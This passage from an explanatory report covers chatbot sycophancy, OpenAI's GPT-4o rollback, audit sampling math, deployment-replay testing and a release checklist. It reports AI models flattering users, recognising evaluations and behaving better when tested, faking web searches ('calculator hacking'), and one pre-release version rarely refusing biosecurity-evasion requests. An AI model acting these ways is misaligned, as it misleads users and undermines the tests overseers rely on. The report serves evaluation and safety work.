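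Users' approval was poor evidence that the update wasn't too flattering, because people tend to approve of flattery. There were still reasons to launch it. Experts' impressions are subjective, a few staff can't represent 500 million weekly users, and a company that cancels an update whenever someone dislikes its tone will release very few updates.

As a hypothetical example, suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and 80 percent of sycophantic updates and 60 percent of sound ones get good A/B results. By Bayes' rule, a good result *raises* the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10 to 13 percent. Suppose also that experts feel uneasy about 60 percent of sycophantic updates and 20 percent of sound ones. If their reactions are independent of the A/B result within each group, their unease raises the chance from 13 to 31 percent.

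That is too low to justify scrapping the update, but high enough to justify delaying it a week to find out what bothered the testers. OpenAI could have asked them for examples, turned those into a test and run it on both versions. Framing the choice as launching or withholding the update left out the option of a short delay.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural faults, such as deception or an unreliable personality, block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give expert trials more weight, improve its other tests, explain small updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer account to a good engineering report on an outage.

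The sycophancy tests appeared three months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model (lower is better). In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. Measuring sycophancy in A/B tests was an improvement on the April tests, which had relied on what users liked.

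However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If a similar scorer graded the tests, the results may overstate the improvement, as BlenderBot 3's quality scores probably did.

The new tests also missed related faults, because a model can do well on a sycophancy test and still respond badly to vulnerable people. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported results from tests that had not existed when the company launched the August version of GPT-5. The share of acceptable replies in difficult cases of emotional reliance rose from 50.7 percent for the August version to 97.6 percent for an October update. In cases where users showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, it rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores don't measure how often ordinary users got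 bad replies, and they probably exaggerate the improvement.

More recent tests use longer conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests in which simulated users adapted what they said to the model's replies, and graders counted every unsafe reply instead of judging only the last one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The card's chapters on safety, health and alignment have no separate section on sycophancy, so they give no newer score to compare with GPT-5's.

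The evidence on the other promises is mixed:

- **Blocking releases.** OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block the wider use of Astra models as coding agents by its own staff. It did so mainly because of the model's hacking abilities, so this is weak evidence that a flattering personality would now stop a public launch.
- **Explaining small updates.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a full system card for an incremental update that October, with its own mental-health tests.
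- **Opt-in early testing.** OpenAI promised an alpha phase only "in some cases" and did not specify which, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept the promise.

Outside specialists get early access to some models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version of the model that, with some external safeguards turned off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this 18 days before launch, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, but the case shows that outside testers can improve a model if they have access early enough.

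### Users' attachment to GPT-4o

The rollback removed the April update but kept GPT-4o itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed its older models from ChatGPT's menu. According to Surge AI, some users protested that GPT-4o had been more personable and engaging and that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

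These users may have valued GPT-4o's warm manner or its familiar habits, so it would be unfair to conclude that they simply missed being flattered. But the GPT-4o they defended was also much more sycophantic than GPT-5 by OpenAI's own measure, and its ratings could not separate warmth or familiarity from sycophancy.

The protest also shows that a model becomes harder to withdraw the longer people have used it. Few people could have grown attached to the April update in four days, but GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for more than a year. A developer who expects to retire a companion-like chatbot should tell users so from the start, give them notice, and let them export their conversations.

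### Why averages hide targeted harm

The April update changed how ChatGPT treated people in general, so users noticed within days. A model that harms only a few of them is much harder to catch. Suppose an update affects 2 percent of users, the share in the experiment on targeted manipulation described earlier, and harms them in 1 percent of their conversations. If everyone holds equally many conversations, the overall rate is:

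0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percent

If an update caused harm in 0.02 percent of conversations, a random audit of 1,000 conversations would miss the problem with probability (1 − 0.0002)^1,000, or about 82 percent. Average ratings would be even less useful for detecting it. If thumbs-ups rose from 80 to 100 percent in the harmful conversations, the overall rate would rise by 0.004 percentage points, which would look like an improvement. With 500 million users each holding one conversation a week, there would be 100,000 harmful conversations every week.

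By the trial-size formula given earlier, auditors would need to read about 15,000 random conversations for a 95 percent chance of finding one harmful case. They can do better by reading more of the conversations where harm is likely. Let p be the overall rate of harm, s the share of all conversations in a chosen group, and c the share of the harm that falls in that group. Then:

rate of harm within the group = pc/s

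Suppose conversations about health, relationships and money are 2 percent of the total but contain 80 percent of the harmful cases. If the overall rate is 0.0002, the rate within this group is 0.0002 × 0.8/0.02 = 0.8 percent. Auditing about 375 of these conversations gives a 95 percent chance of finding a case, a fortieth of the number needed when sampling from all conversations. Auditing 1,000 would almost certainly turn up one.

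The groups should reflect how the harm might arise. Useful ones include long conversations, personal advice, people who use the chatbot many times a day, chats that draw on stored memories, and highly rated replies. To estimate the overall rate, the developer has to weight each group's rate by its real share of conversations. Eight harmful cases in 1,000 from the group above, which makes up 2 percent of conversations, would contribute 0.8 percent × 0.02, or 0.016 percent, to the overall rate. Any harmful cases in other conversations would add to that.

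A random sample is still necessary, because the developer may have chosen the wrong groups. A language model can screen the conversations first. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations, a sample of 15,000 gives about 150 false alarms and up to three real cases. A person can read these in a day or two. If the model misses half the real cases, the sample has to be twice as large.

Auditors should also read several conversations from the same user to see whether bad replies keep going to the same people, which a sample of single conversations can't show. This doesn't reduce the amount of reading. At 100 conversations per user, they would need about 235 users, or 23,500 conversations, for the same 95 percent chance.

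### Models that recognise tests

Even a test of the right behaviour can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a test for political sycophancy, which the evaluators called "somewhat clumsy", and asked them to be honest about it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs in 14 percent of its GPT-5 samples that the model recognised an alignment evaluation. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* concludes that Apollo could not rule out worse behaviour in deployment.

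Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

A model may detect a test without changing its behaviour, but OpenAI has acknowledged that such detection has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. A failure is still useful, because a model that misbehaves even when it detects a likely test probably misbehaves elsewhere too.

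### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to test a new model on messages that real users have already sent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes a recent conversation with the current model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for known faults, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, OpenAI grades real replies in the same way to check its predictions.

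The replayed conversations showed few signs of being tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the records from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations and 5.4 percent of the real ones. A newer model such as GPT-6.2 Astra might detect differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

In 13 cases where a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 7 times. But for GPT-5.4, replaying was no better overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as before. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per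 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

For a developer worried about flattery, the method has two further limits. It tests one reply at a time, so it can't show how a person changes over weeks of agreement. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow training and left out temporary chats, so its sample, like the one from BlenderBot 3's consent box, may underrepresent painful subjects. Williams and colleagues add that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replays, and suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, as in the calculation above.

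A new demo has no earlier conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, the public collection mentioned earlier, and it correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time. That makes it a reasonable start until the developer has its own records.

### When to roll back

Some faults will still reach users. The developer should decide before release what would make it withdraw an update, because after a launch people have reasons to explain away bad signs.

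A simple way to decide when to pause an update is to count the harmful replies found in the audit of risky conversations. Suppose the old version gives 8 harmful replies per 1,000 such conversations, and auditors check 1,000 every day. If the rate hasn't changed, they will find 16 or more on fewer than 1 percent of days, so 16 is a sensible threshold for pausing the update. If the rate has doubled, they have about a 53 percent chance of reaching 16 on any one day and a 90 percent chance of doing so within three days. Daily checks will also produce about three false alarms a year, which is acceptable if a pause is easy to reverse.

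The old version's fault rate can change for reasons unrelated to an update. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. A developer should therefore keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a few weeks and compare their fault rate with that of users on the new version over the same days.

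A gradual rollout also limits how many people a bad update reaches. OpenAI went from a small A/B test to all users in two days. If it had paused at 1 percent of its weekly users, about 5 million people would have had the update, still enough to find a fault as rare as the one in the example. Cursor's five-hour training cycle leaves no time for such a pause, so a developer working at that speed has to rely on automated tests and the ability to restore the previous version immediately.

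After restoring the old weights, the developer should keep ratings of the withdrawn version out of later training, because they may reward the fault that caused the rollback. It should also check what the faulty version saved in the chatbot's memory of each user.

### A release checklist

1. List the ways the update could harm users who like it. Give each one a test and a score that blocks the release.
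2. Test the combined update, not just its parts. If a fault appears, retrain with one change left out at a time.
3. Run the fixed tests, including old attacks, sycophancy, emotional reliance and plain questions about subjects that a few accounts have rated heavily.
4. Replay recent conversations through the old and new versions. Read a random sample and a larger share of the risky groups.
5. Have experts hold long conversations with the model and write down their concerns before they see any scores. Ask them directly whether it flatters.
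6. Give one named person the power to stop the release, and choose someone whose job doesn't depend on how many people use the chatbot. Any expert's concern should delay the launch until someone has investigated it.
7. Run a small A/B test. Measure the faults themselves as well as users' approval, and ask some people again a week later.
8. Write down the rollback triggers: a score on the daily audit, a gap between the old and new versions, or a single confirmed case of encouraging self-harm. Keep the old version ready and practise restoring it.
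9. Tell users before the rollout what has changed, which faults are known and how to report others.
10. Release in steps, early in the week, with someone on duty who can withdraw the update without asking permission.
11. If a trigger is met, change the system prompt if that will help at once, then restore the old version. Tell users what happened and which advice they may want to reconsider, and add a test for the fault before trying again.
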